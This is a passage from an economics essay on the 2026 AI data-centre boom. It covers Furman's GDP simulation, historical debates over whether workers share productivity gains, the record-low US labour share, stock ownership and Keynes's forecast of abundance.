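This kind of subtraction removes the servers from investment but leaves them in imports, which count as a minus in GDP. GDP without the $10 million server would therefore appear $10 million lower, although buying it did not raise GDP. The subtraction also assumes that nothing else would have happened instead. With fewer data centres going up, interest rates might have been lower, and other companies might have borrowed more to build other things.

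### Furman's simulation

Furman's 2026 estimate deals with both problems. He used FRB/US, a Federal Reserve staff forecasting model, to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending began to exceed the trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. Imports accounted for about one percentage point of that.

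The remaining direct boost is about 0.3 percent of GDP, and the model's final estimate is about the same. Construction workers spend their wages, which raises output further, but the model's central bank responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which lowers output again.

Since ChatGPT's release, seven companies tied to the AI build-out have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the stock market has risen by about half. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and in Furman's model this spending adds about as much to GDP as the construction does.

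| | Change in GDP | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Build-out alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 percent | −0.1 points |
| Build-out and stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6 percent | −0.3 points |
| Build-out alone, end of 2028, if the excess stays at 1.6 percent of GDP | +0.45 percent | −0.25 points |
| Build-out alone, end of 2028, if the excess keeps growing by half a point a year | +0.7 percent | −0.35 points |

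These effects are on the level of GDP, so an increase of 0.6 percent since mid-2024 comes to less than 0.3 points of growth a year. Some of that increase came from people working more, since unemployment was lower, so the boom can have added only a few tenths of a percent in total to output per hour. The boom cannot explain why productivity growth rose after 2019, and it began only in mid-2024, so it can have had little to do with that year's growth of 3 percent.

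Furman stresses that this is only one model. It assumes a 75 percent import share, and the trade data suggest that the true share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller. Soto and colleagues instead added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computer equipment. They found a meaningful contribution to growth between the start of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, though it varied considerably between quarters as equipment shipments arrived. Their total includes software unrelated to AI, so it is probably too high.

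The simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gain from using AI and anything the new data centres produce once they are running. Furman thinks productivity gains from AI have begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". His estimate covers only the building boom, so it doesn't show whether AI is useful at work.

### What the data centres have yet to add

Once a data centre opens, it counts as part of the country's capital and should appear in growth accounting as more capital per hour of work. By 2024 there was little sign of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that information-processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to the growth of capital that year, less than in either of the previous two years. Total capital grew no faster in 2025 than in 2024, although the 2025 estimate is preliminary.

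Other investment has also been shrinking. By Furman's figures, private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, adjusted for construction costs, spending on factories fell by 22 percent and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13 percent each. Data centres probably did not cause all of this, since companies had other reasons to build fewer offices. But the American economy was already near full employment when the boom began, so builders and electricians working on data centres are often unavailable for other projects.

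Furman's model implies that if the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, GDP growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would happen even if office workers were benefiting more from AI than ever. Productivity in the industries that use AI would be a better guide to AI's value, particularly if that productivity kept rising after construction ended.

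The AI boom has so far brought households slightly lower unemployment and, in Furman's simulation, higher interest rates. Higher rates discourage house-building, so data-centre construction may for now be making housing, one of the things people most lack, a little scarcer.

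## Whether workers shared in the gains of earlier technologies

The case for abundance also depends on productivity gains reaching most people. Pessimists often cite Britain's industrial revolution, when wages lagged behind output for decades, while optimists cite the decades after 1945, when pay and productivity rose together in most rich countries.

### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reported that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, which closed most of the gap between them that had opened by 1840. The rate of profit rose from about 10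 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth, then levelled off.

In Allen's explanation, new machines made each worker more productive, which increased the need for factories, tools and housing in the growing towns, much as extra workers would have. Firms could not easily manage with less capital. Allen estimates that if capital became 10 percent more expensive relative to labour, they would use only about 2 percent less of it per worker. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners took a growing share of income, whether or not employers had become greedier.

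Those owners also paid for the new capital, since workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents:

investment ÷ GDP = 0.196 × profits' share of income + 0.138 × rents' share of income

By his figures, profits were 23 percent of national income in 1780 and rents 21 percent, so the formula gives investment of 7.5 percent of GDP. By 1850 profits were 42 percent and rents 10.5 percent, which raises investment to 9.7 percent. Eventually the stock of capital grew as fast as the need for it, and from then on wages rose with output.

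When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages almost kept up with output throughout, because there were fewer new workers to house and equip. The model also gets the timing of the recovery about right, which is decent evidence in its favour because Allen had fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860.

### The dispute over wages and prices

A real wage is a money wage divided by the cost of living, and historians disagree about both. Allen used Charles Feinstein's compilation of manual workers' earnings. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) also adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

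Gregory Clark is the best-known optimist. In a draft of *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), he calls unskilled workers the greatest beneficiaries of the industrial revolution so far. Part of his case is that, over the very long run, the share of income going to owners of land and capital fell from typically half or more in farming societies to normally less than a quarter in modern ones. That could be true even if the first 60 years were bad for workers. But Clark also uses a different price index, which makes real wages grow much faster in those years. Allen replied in *Pessimism preserved* with an index built from the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and his results were much closer to Feinstein's.

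Most wage series start from a day's pay and assume that people worked about 250 days a year. In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, and found faster income growth during the industrial revolution. Comparing yearly with daily pay, they infer that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300. This weakens the case for a pause in incomes, but it also suggests that workers earned more partly by working more days. Someone who goes from 250 days to 300 at the same daily rate earns 20 percent more but has 50 fewer days off.

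Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, compares the main estimates:

| Source | Rise in average real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12 percent |
| Allen, using his own price index | 18 percent |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 percent |
| Clark | 46.5 percent |

Crafts also found that output per worker had risen by about 38 percent, not 46. He accepts Allen's wage series but rejects his conclusion, arguing that the workers' cost of living is the wrong price index for judging how employers and workers divided the proceeds. Workers care what their wages will buy, while employers care what labor costs relative to the price of the goods it produces. Cotton cloth, much of it exported, became far cheaper, so the two measures diverged.

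Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent. Wages rose by 40 percent measured against the price of output, but by only 27 percent measured against the cost of living. Labour's share of national income was 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800 and 59 percent in 1840. Profits took a growing share, mostly at the expense of landlords.

If Crafts is right, the fall in labour's share that Allen's model explains hardly happened. Workers' wages still bought only 27 percent more after 70 years, but they would have risen so little mainly because of slow growth in productivity and the price of what workers bought, rather than a shift of income from wages to profits.

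### "Power and Progress"

Workers in some trades suffered disasters that the averages don't show. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 with the machines of 1795. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home. Crafts reports that hand weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 the pay was back to 75 pence. The number of hand weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

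The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had changed his mind. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that the weavers' distress probably influenced him. The article restates the argument of their 2023 book, *Power and Progress*, against the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages.

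Their argument depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. For example, ten people in a warehouse might handle 1,000 parcels a day, or 100 each, and an eleventh would add 80 more. The owner then installs a sorting machine and keeps two people, who handle 1,200 parcels a day, or 600 each. A third person would now add only 20. Average productivity has risen sixfold, but the owner has less reason than before to hire or to raise pay to attract workers.

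Automation can help workers if cheaper goods lead to more hiring elsewhere, as when cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers gain more reliably when technology also creates new tasks for people, which became common in Britain only after about 1850. They argue that workers also need some power to share in the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factories also let owners watch workers closely and set their hours, so working conditions could get worse even where pay didn't fall.

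Crafts had already challenged this use of history in 2020, in reply to earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. He agrees that machines ruined the hand weavers, but thinks it "misguided" to treat the industrial revolution as a precedent for a traumatic shock to the whole labour market. The dates also only partly fit the argument about power. By Allen's figures, real wages grew 0.86 percent a year from 1830 to 1860, before most working men could vote, and 1.61 percent a year from 1860 to 1900, as the vote and legal unions spread. But Britain also had much more capital by then.

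*Power and Progress* is more convincing about what can go wrong than about how officials could choose better inventions, because it is hard to predict which technologies will help workers. A government that judged the spinning machine by the spinners it displaced might have banned it and prevented the boom for weavers that it caused, while a government that looked only at the boom would have been unprepared for the power loom.

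### Shared growth after 1945

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning American think tank, tracks productivity alongside the hourly pay and benefits of production and non-supervisory workers. This group makes up about 80 percent of private-sector employees and excludes highly paid managers. The table gives growth rates calculated from EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap*. The productivity figures cover the whole economy and leave out output that only replaces worn-out capital.

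| Percent a year | Productivity | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1973–95 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 1995–2007 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 2007 to early 2026 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Pay nearly doubled in the first 25 years. Output and wages grew even faster in Western Europe and Japan, which had to rebuild after the war.

Economists have several explanations for why workers shared in this growth. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasise schooling, which for decades supplied educated workers faster than new technology increased the demand for them, and so limited how much more they earned than other workers. Others emphasise unions, which represented about a third of American workers in the mid-1950s and about a tenth now. New tasks also mattered. David Autor and three co-authors estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940.

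The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) argues that policy largely determined whether workers shared in productivity gains. In its account, governments deliberately spread the gains until the late 1970s. They then tolerated more unemployment, raised the minimum wage less often, cut top tax rates and failed to update labour law as employers grew more hostile to unions. EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap* also cites globalisation carried out on corporations' terms.

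These conditions all held in the same decades and many weakened together, so timing alone cannot show which mattered most. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021), in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada*, found that typical pay had fallen behind productivity in both countries. This comparison helps a little, because about three in ten Canadian workers still belong to unions. The decline of American unions can therefore be only part of the explanation.

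### The American gap since 1973

In EPI's data, productivity rose by 95 percent from the start of 1973 to the start of 2026, while typical pay rose by 32 percent. A gap like this can have three sources. Workers as a group may receive a smaller share of output. The prices of what they buy may rise faster than the prices of what the country produces, which include machinery as well as consumer goods. And high earners may pull the average, or mean, away from the median, which is the pay of the worker in the middle. For small changes:

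growth of median pay ≈ growth of productivity + growth of labour's share − (consumer inflation − producer inflation) − growth of (mean pay ÷ median pay)

With invented figures, suppose that output per hour rises by 80 percent over several decades:

| Change along the way | Measure | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| – | Output per hour | 80 percent |
| Labour's share falls from 65 to 60 percent | Mean pay, at producer prices | 66 percent |
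| Consumer prices rise 10 percent more than producer prices | Mean pay, at consumer prices | 51 percent |
| Mean pay rises 20 percent more than median pay | Median pay, at consumer prices | 26 percent |

The fall in the labour share, which gets much of the public attention, can't explain most of the gap between typical pay and productivity. Humphries and Weisdorf cite a fall in the American share from 65 to 60 percent since the 1980s, which would leave average pay about 8 percent lower relative to output. Typical pay in EPI's data is 33 percent lower relative to productivity than in 1973. In 2015 EPI's Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel attributed over two-thirds of the gap since 1973 to inequality and most of the rest to a difference in prices. They counted both the falling labour share and the widening difference between high and ordinary earners as inequality. EPI attributes the whole gap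 in its current series to inequality, which implies that the series no longer includes the price difference.

*Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America's Affordability Crisis*, an article in the magazine of the AFT, a teachers' union, calculates that typical hourly pay would be 43 percent higher if it had kept pace with productivity since 1979. A full-time worker on the median wage would then earn almost $23,000 more a year. The calculation assumes the economy would have grown just as fast if income had been shared differently.

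The size of the gap between productivity and median pay does not show whether faster productivity growth still helps workers. Suppose other forces reduce median pay growth by one percentage point a year. Pay then grows by 0.5 percent when productivity grows by 1.5 percent, and by 1.5 percent when productivity grows by 2.5 percent. The gap widens equally in both cases, but workers are much better off in the second.

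In *Productivity and Pay*, Stansbury and Summers (2017) tested whether the link between productivity growth and pay growth had broken. They found that from 1973 to 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay. For production and non-supervisory workers, the group EPI follows, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7 points. EPI replied that small changes in how the study accounts for unemployment substantially weaken some of the results.

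EPI's data offer some support for both sides. From 1973–95 to 1995–2007, productivity growth rose by 1.1 percentage points and typical pay growth rose by about the same amount, as Stansbury and Summers would predict. But unemployment was also very low in the late 1990s, which EPI would emphasise. After 2007, productivity growth slowed by half a percentage point while pay growth hardly changed, so the link between productivity and pay is weak at best.

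The two readings are compatible. EPI is right that typical workers have received much less than productivity growth could have given them, and Stansbury and Summers are probably right that these workers would have received even less if productivity had grown more slowly. Productivity growth probably still helps workers despite the gap, but that does not mean growth alone will close it.

Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology had caused the gap. They reasoned that if it had, typical pay should have fallen behind fastest when productivity grew fastest, but they found little sign of this. The test could miss technologies that displace many workers but save employers little money, because these would raise inequality without raising productivity much. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts the result for past technologies but warns that future ones may behave differently.

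### How little innovators keep

Inventors and their companies usually keep only a small part of what an invention is worth. In a 2004 paper, "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy", William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to buyers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the gain, and that this profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up.

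In a hypothetical example, an invention saves the country $100 million a year. Its owner keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less each year after that. Over 16 years the invention saves $1.6 billion, of which the owner keeps about $34 million, or 2.1 percent. These totals do not discount future gains.

The estimate supports the optimists' claim that competition spreads the benefits of technology widely. But 2.2 percent of a very large sum can still make a few people very rich. If an innovation is worth $1 trillion and 1,000 shareholders split 2.2 percent of it equally, they get $22 million each. The remaining 97.8 percent, divided equally among 130 million households, comes to about $7,500 each. Everyone gains in this example, but wealth becomes more unequal. The 2.2 percent figure is an average for a period that ended in 2001, and it covers only the extra profits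 from innovation, not the ordinary returns on capital or the salaries of highly paid staff.

Buyers are also workers, and some can lose far more in wages than they save on prices. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, each household spends £4 a year on cloth, and five of them earn £40 a year each from weaving. The power loom halves both the price of cloth and the weavers' pay, and competition passes all of the saving to buyers, leaving nothing for the inventor. The village saves £200 a year on cloth, or £2 per household, while the weavers lose £100 in wages. The village is £100 a year better off overall, but each weaver's household is £18 a year poorer.

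## Who is receiving the gains now

In the United States in 2026, the clearest divide in who is gaining is between wage earners and business owners. Workers' share of what businesses produce has reached a record low, and real hourly pay has stopped growing. AI's role is less clear, because the biggest change over the past year was in prices.

### Two measures of the labour share

The labour share is the part of output or income that workers receive as wages and benefits. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measure, it was 52.8 percent for nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By the Commerce Department's national accounts, it was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year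 since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that the share going to corporate profits was the highest on record.

Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and governments earn from production in a country, so in principle it equals GDP. The Commerce Department's share covers the whole economy but includes only the pay of employees. The BLS share covers only businesses, but adds an estimate for the self-employed, on the assumption that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. An invented country with an income of $1,000 shows the difference:

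| Source of income | Amount | Commerce Department | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of business employees | $400 | Labour | Labour |
| Income of the self-employed | $60 | Not labour | $45 labour, $15 not |
| Pay of government employees | $100 | Labour | Left out |
| Wear on government buildings | $20 | Not labour | Left out |
| Rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves | $80 | Not labour | Left out |
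| Profits, interest and other business income | $340 | Not labour | Not labour |
| Labour share | | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50 percent | 445 ÷ 800 = 56 percent |

The BLS version is better for judging how businesses divide what they produce, because the Commerce version would fall if a million employees became freelancers and did the same work for the same money.

Most of the decline in workers' share of national income came before chatbots. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports BLS data showing that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a share of 63.9 percent for early 2000.

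Small changes between quarters mean less, because the BLS often revises them. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, later reported 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 as a new record low. Both reports can be right only if the BLS had raised the 2025 figure before the second one appeared. The BLS has since lowered the first-quarter 2026 figure to 53.7 percent.

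### Why the share fell so fast

Total pay is hourly pay times hours, and the value of output is its price times its quantity. The labour share is the first divided by the second. Since quantity divided by hours is output per hour, for small changes:

growth of labour share ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of output prices − growth of output per hour

The September figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give these results for all businesses, including farms:

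| Year to the second quarter of | Hourly pay | Output prices | Output per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +5.6 percent | +2.2 percent | +3.3 percent | +0.1 percent |
| 2025 | +4.3 percent | +2.0 percent | +2.1 percent | +0.2 percent |
| 2026 | +3.5 percent | +4.7 percent | +2.1 percent | −3.3 percent |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the latest pay growth at 3.6 percent, which made the fall in the share 3.2 percent. The fall is measured as a percentage of the share itself, not in percentage points, so a fall of 3.3 percent takes a share of 54.6 percent down to 52.8 percent.

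The table doesn't support GDN Online's explanation for the record low, which is a productivity boom in which output has grown faster than wages. Output per hour grew by 2.1 percent in each of the last two years, and faster in the year before that, when the labour share held steady. The labour share's growth rate was 3.5 percentage points lower in the latest year than in the previous one. Faster price rises account for 2.7 of those points and slower pay growth for the other 0.8.

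The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. According to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. The labour share is unit labour cost divided by the price of output, so it fell unless prices fell at least as fast. If prices rose at an annual rate of 3 percent, for example, the BLS share fell from 52.8 to about 52.3 percent.

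The price of a unit of output covers pay and everything else (profits, interest, rent, worn-out equipment and taxes such as tariffs). In the year to mid-2026, pay per unit rose by 1.4 percent and everything else by 8.8 percent. If a unit sold for $100 at the start of that year, pay rose from $54.60 to about $55.40, and everything else rose from $45.40 to $49.40. Everything other than pay therefore accounted for five-sixths of the $4.80 price increase.

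Much of the extra money went to profits. Nonfinancial corporations earned 17.8 percent more profit per unit of output than a year earlier. If profits were 15 percent of the price to begin with, that increase alone would raise the price by about 2.7 percent. Crosby reports that total corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 percent, between the first and second quarters. These figures don't show why companies were able to charge more.

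### Did AI cause it?

S&P Global (2026) cites two economists who think AI contributed. Heather Long, of the credit union Navy Federal, argues that companies' heavy spending on AI equipment is shifting income towards capital, with most of the returns going to shareholders. James Knightley, of the bank ING, argues that AI has raised productivity enough for many firms to delay or reduce hiring.

Working hours rose by only 0.4 percent in the year to mid-2026, which fits Knightley's argument. But hours had grown even more slowly in the two years before that, and the labour share did not fall then. Productivity growth also did not speed up, as it should have if AI had suddenly let firms manage with fewer people.

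Long's argument is harder to dismiss, because a company that sells AI computing at a high profit lowers the national labour share even if none of its customers has replaced a worker. But profits per unit grew even faster in the second quarter of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a jump like this can happen without AI.

AI could also have weakened workers' bargaining position. Pay growth slowed while inflation rose, and employees who fear that software could replace them may not ask for a raise. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites an estimate that employers may already electronically monitor 70 percent of American workers in some form. It also describes research on employers that use AI to set individual workers' pay. Both practices could shift power to employers, but neither is new enough to explain a sharp change in a single year.

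In a speech on 12 November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that labour's share of US national income began to fall in 2001 and fell faster after the pandemic, especially over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Part of the decline comes from changes in how income is assigned to labour and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Barr mentioned three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competing companies, and weaker bargaining power.

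AI cannot have caused a decline that began in 2001, and the case that it caused the latest drop is weak so far. Industry figures would provide a better test. If AI caused the latest drop, profits should have risen most among the companies that sell it, or workers' share should have fallen most in the industries that use it.

### Pay and household budgets

Workers can be better off with a smaller share if the total grows fast enough, but in the year to mid-2026 it did not. Real hourly compensation in nonfarm businesses, which includes benefits and adjusts for consumer prices, fell 0.1 percent. For all businesses it fell 0.3 percent, after rising 1.8 percent the year before.

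Over a longer period, workers have gained, but less than productivity growth would have allowed. In mid-2026, output per hour in the business sector was 20 percent higher than its 2017 average, and real hourly compensation was 9.5 percent higher. The compensation figure is an average, which high earners can raise.

Household income is closer to what families live on because it includes pensions, benefits and investment income, and depends on how many people in the home work. The Census Bureau put the median at $83,730 in 2024, which was not significantly different from 2023 after inflation. The official poverty rate fell 0.4 percentage points to 10.6 percent. The typical household had seen no obvious surge in income two years after ChatGPT's release, but these figures predate the wide use of AI agents and the steep fall in the labour share.

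Barr cited a Federal Reserve survey in which 31 percent of respondents in 2025 lacked the cash to cover an emergency expense of $500 or more. This may not show up in national consumption figures, because rich households' purchases alone can raise total spending, as shareholders' purchases do in Furman's simulation.

### Who owns the shares

The rise in AI shares has done little for most Americans directly, because they own few shares or none. Barr drew on the central bank's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances:

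| Households | Share of US wealth |
|---|---|
| Richest 0.1 percent | One-sixth |
| Richest 1 percent | About a third |
| Richest tenth | Nearly three-quarters |
| Poorer half | About 2 percent |

The exact shares depend on the data. In a July speech posted by the Bank for International Settlements, Barr put the richest tenth's share at 59 percent, though his numbers for the poorer half and the richest 0.1 percent were close to the later figures.

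EconoTimes reports that the 40 percent of households between the median and the top tenth owned 17 percent of publicly traded shares by value. If the poorer half owned 1 percent, the top tenth owned the remaining 82 percent. Suppose AI shares add $1 trillion to American households' wealth, divided in proportion to these holdings. With 130 million households, the average gain would be about $63,000 per household in the top tenth, $3,300 in the next 40 percent, and $150 in the poorer half.

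This calculation assumes that people own AI shares in the same proportions as other shares, which is roughly true of anyone who saves through a fund that tracks the whole market. Founders and early investors own far more. Barr estimated that the 400 richest Americans' share of national wealth rose from 3 percent in 2022 to roughly 4 percent. He called the estimate rough because it combines a magazine's list of billionaires with the central bank's survey. The increase also includes fortunes from other industries.

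A middle-class household's main asset is more often its home, and Barr said that housing had grown more slowly in value than business equity. Gains on a home are hard to spend without moving or borrowing, and higher house prices make life harder for renters.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

People at the start of their careers are the most likely to have lost work to AI. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab used payroll records to compare young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with young workers in other jobs. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to the others, even within the same companies.

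A relative fall can sound worse than it is. If a company goes from 100 young programmers to 94 while its young warehouse staff grow from 100 to 108, the number of young programmers has fallen 13 percent relative to the warehouse staff, but only six of their jobs have gone. Comparing people within one company rules out the possibility that the whole company was shrinking, but not a slump in programming itself, for instance because technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

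Equitable Growth cites other research finding that unemployment among recent graduates was already rising before chatbots arrived. It also cites a Yale Budget Lab analysis of a government household survey, which found that AI had not yet reduced the need for mental work. The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible if employers hired fewer junior staff and kept or added senior staff. Total employment could then stay the same while starting a career became harder.

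In the customer-support trial described earlier, beginners gained most from the AI assistant. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, since they now become useful sooner, or by managing with fewer. The trial could not show which would happen, because it followed people who already had jobs.

By late 2026 there was still no sign of mass displacement of workers. In September, Federal Reserve governor Barr saw no material effect of AI on the labour market (Campbell, *Barr*, 2026). In November he said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but that AI might already be replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

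### Rich and poor countries

People in rich countries are more likely to use AI. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in the global North (mostly rich countries) used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the global South. The gap had widened slightly over the year. These estimates rely partly on data from Microsoft's own products, so they are probably better for comparing regions than for counting users.

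Cost is one reason. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, which is 0.3 percent of American GDP per person but 12 percent of the roughly $2,000 that Amodei gives for sub-Saharan Africa. Free versions have no subscription fee, but people still need electricity, a device and an internet connection to use them.

The benefits of AI may be spread even less equally than its use. In a 2025 working paper, economists at the International Monetary Fund projected that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, which have fewer jobs that AI can help with and are less ready to adopt it. This estimate comes from a model, not from observed gains. A free chatbot could help people more in a village without a doctor than in a city with many, although growth figures would barely reflect this. The profits from AI, however, go mainly to shareholders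 in the rich countries where its developers and suppliers are based.

### Two views of the boom

Barr and the economics writer Noah Smith both thought in the autumn of 2026 that AI could benefit ordinary people, but Barr was more worried about who would own the gains. In his November speech he described two possible futures. In one, AI companies keep competing until the technology becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did, and small businesses can buy skills they could never afford. In the other, a few companies and their investors collect most of the returns, small firms struggle to get comparable tools, and labour's share of income keeps falling.

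He did not claim to know which was more likely. IANS's *US* (2026) quotes him as seeing "significant evidence" that AI was making some workers more productive and even creating new occupations. He also thought competition among developers had so far kept access fairly broad. He advised preparing for serious short-term disruption, because workers have trouble adjusting when the labour market changes quickly.

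*What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) replies to the economist Paul Krugman, who had called AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that does nothing for most people. Krugman noted that total business construction spending had stayed flat despite the boom, and cited Van Nieuwerburgh's finding that construction work accounts for only about a third of a data centre's cost.

Smith answers that the number of jobs is a better measure than spending. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce, even though 13 percent of construction workers are undocumented and the government has been deporting some of them. The kinds of workers that data centres need have gained the most jobs, and construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. Smith also argues that Krugman ignores benefits to public finances, the wider economy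 and consumers.

The job figures show that Krugman's "nothing" is an exaggeration, but they don't show how many of the jobs AI created. Total construction employment also includes people who build houses, roads and factories, and some of the electricians now working on data centres would have had other work without the boom. Higher wages are stronger evidence for Smith, since companies that compete for scarce electricians have to pay them more even if they create no extra jobs. But deportations also make workers scarce, so the boom isn't the only cause of the higher wages.

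The fall of 0.1 percentage points in unemployment in Furman's simulation is roughly 170,000 people in a labour force of some 170 million, a small benefit for the country, though a real one for those people. Consumers gain too, but the median user's valuation of about $11 a month would not make up for a noticeable fall in real pay. A 1 percent fall costs a full-time worker on $30 an hour about $50 a month.

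Smith acknowledges that nobody knows the long-term effects on income and wealth, and that ordinary Americans could be getting more from the boom than they are. He disagrees with Krugman about the present, while Barr is mainly concerned with the future. Construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building, but whoever owns a data centre can earn income from it for years. Competition could pass much of that income on to customers through lower prices, as Nordhaus estimates it did with most innovations. The jump in profits in 2026 suggests that, across American business as a whole, competition was not yet doing so.

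## Why cheaper goods need not end scarcity

Even if competition passed all of AI's savings on to customers, people could still lack the things they most want. The last premise in the case for abundance is that the gains extend to those things. John Maynard Keynes relied on a similar premise in a 1930 forecast, and nearly all of the century it covered has now passed.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. People would soon be able to do the work of farms, mines and factories with a quarter of the effort. He thought most people would still want some work, and that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy them.

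He was right about income. American growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). At that pace, income per person in 2026 is about 6.7 times its 1930 level.

Keynes was wrong about working hours. The full-time American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but it has fallen little since. Private-sector employees, including part-timers, now average about 34 hours. Americans could afford to work less, since a fifteen-hour week at today's output per hour would still give them about three times their average income in 1930.

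One explanation is that higher pay makes free time more expensive. Someone who earns $60 an hour gives up $60 to spend an extra hour in the garden. Another is that people wanted things Keynes's readers could not buy, such as jet travel and antibiotics. Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative ones, which people feel only if meeting them "lifts us above" others, and he admitted that relative needs might have no limit. In Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes*, the economist Robert Frank argues that comparison matters even more than Keynes realised, because people judge whether a house or a suit is good enough by what those around them have.

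Many workers also had little choice about their hours. Typical American pay has lagged behind productivity since 1973, and few employers offer fifteen-hour jobs with health insurance. German workers average about 1,340 hours a year and Americans about 1,800. Technology can't explain the gap, since both countries have much the same machines. Economists disagree about whether taxes matter more than unions and labour law. But even Germans average about 26 hours a week, so institutions are probably only part of the reason people still work more than fifteen.

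### Baumol's cost disease

Some of the things people work for have become more expensive relative to everything else. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why, using the performing arts as an example. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, or they will leave.

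Imagine a country of 100 workers who all earn the same. Half of them each make 1,000 shirts a year, and the other half each teach 20 pupils. A school place costs as much as 50 shirts, because both take a twentieth of a worker's year. New machines then let each factory worker make twice as many shirts, while teachers still teach 20 pupils. Schools have to match factory pay to keep their teachers, so a school place now costs as much as 100 shirts.

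The effect on growth depends on what people want. Suppose they always want 50 shirts for every school place:

| Shirts per factory worker | Price of a school place | Teachers, and their share of spending | School places | Growth in both goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 shirts | 50 percent | 1,000 | – |
| 2,000 | 100 shirts | 67 percent | 1,333 | 33 percent |
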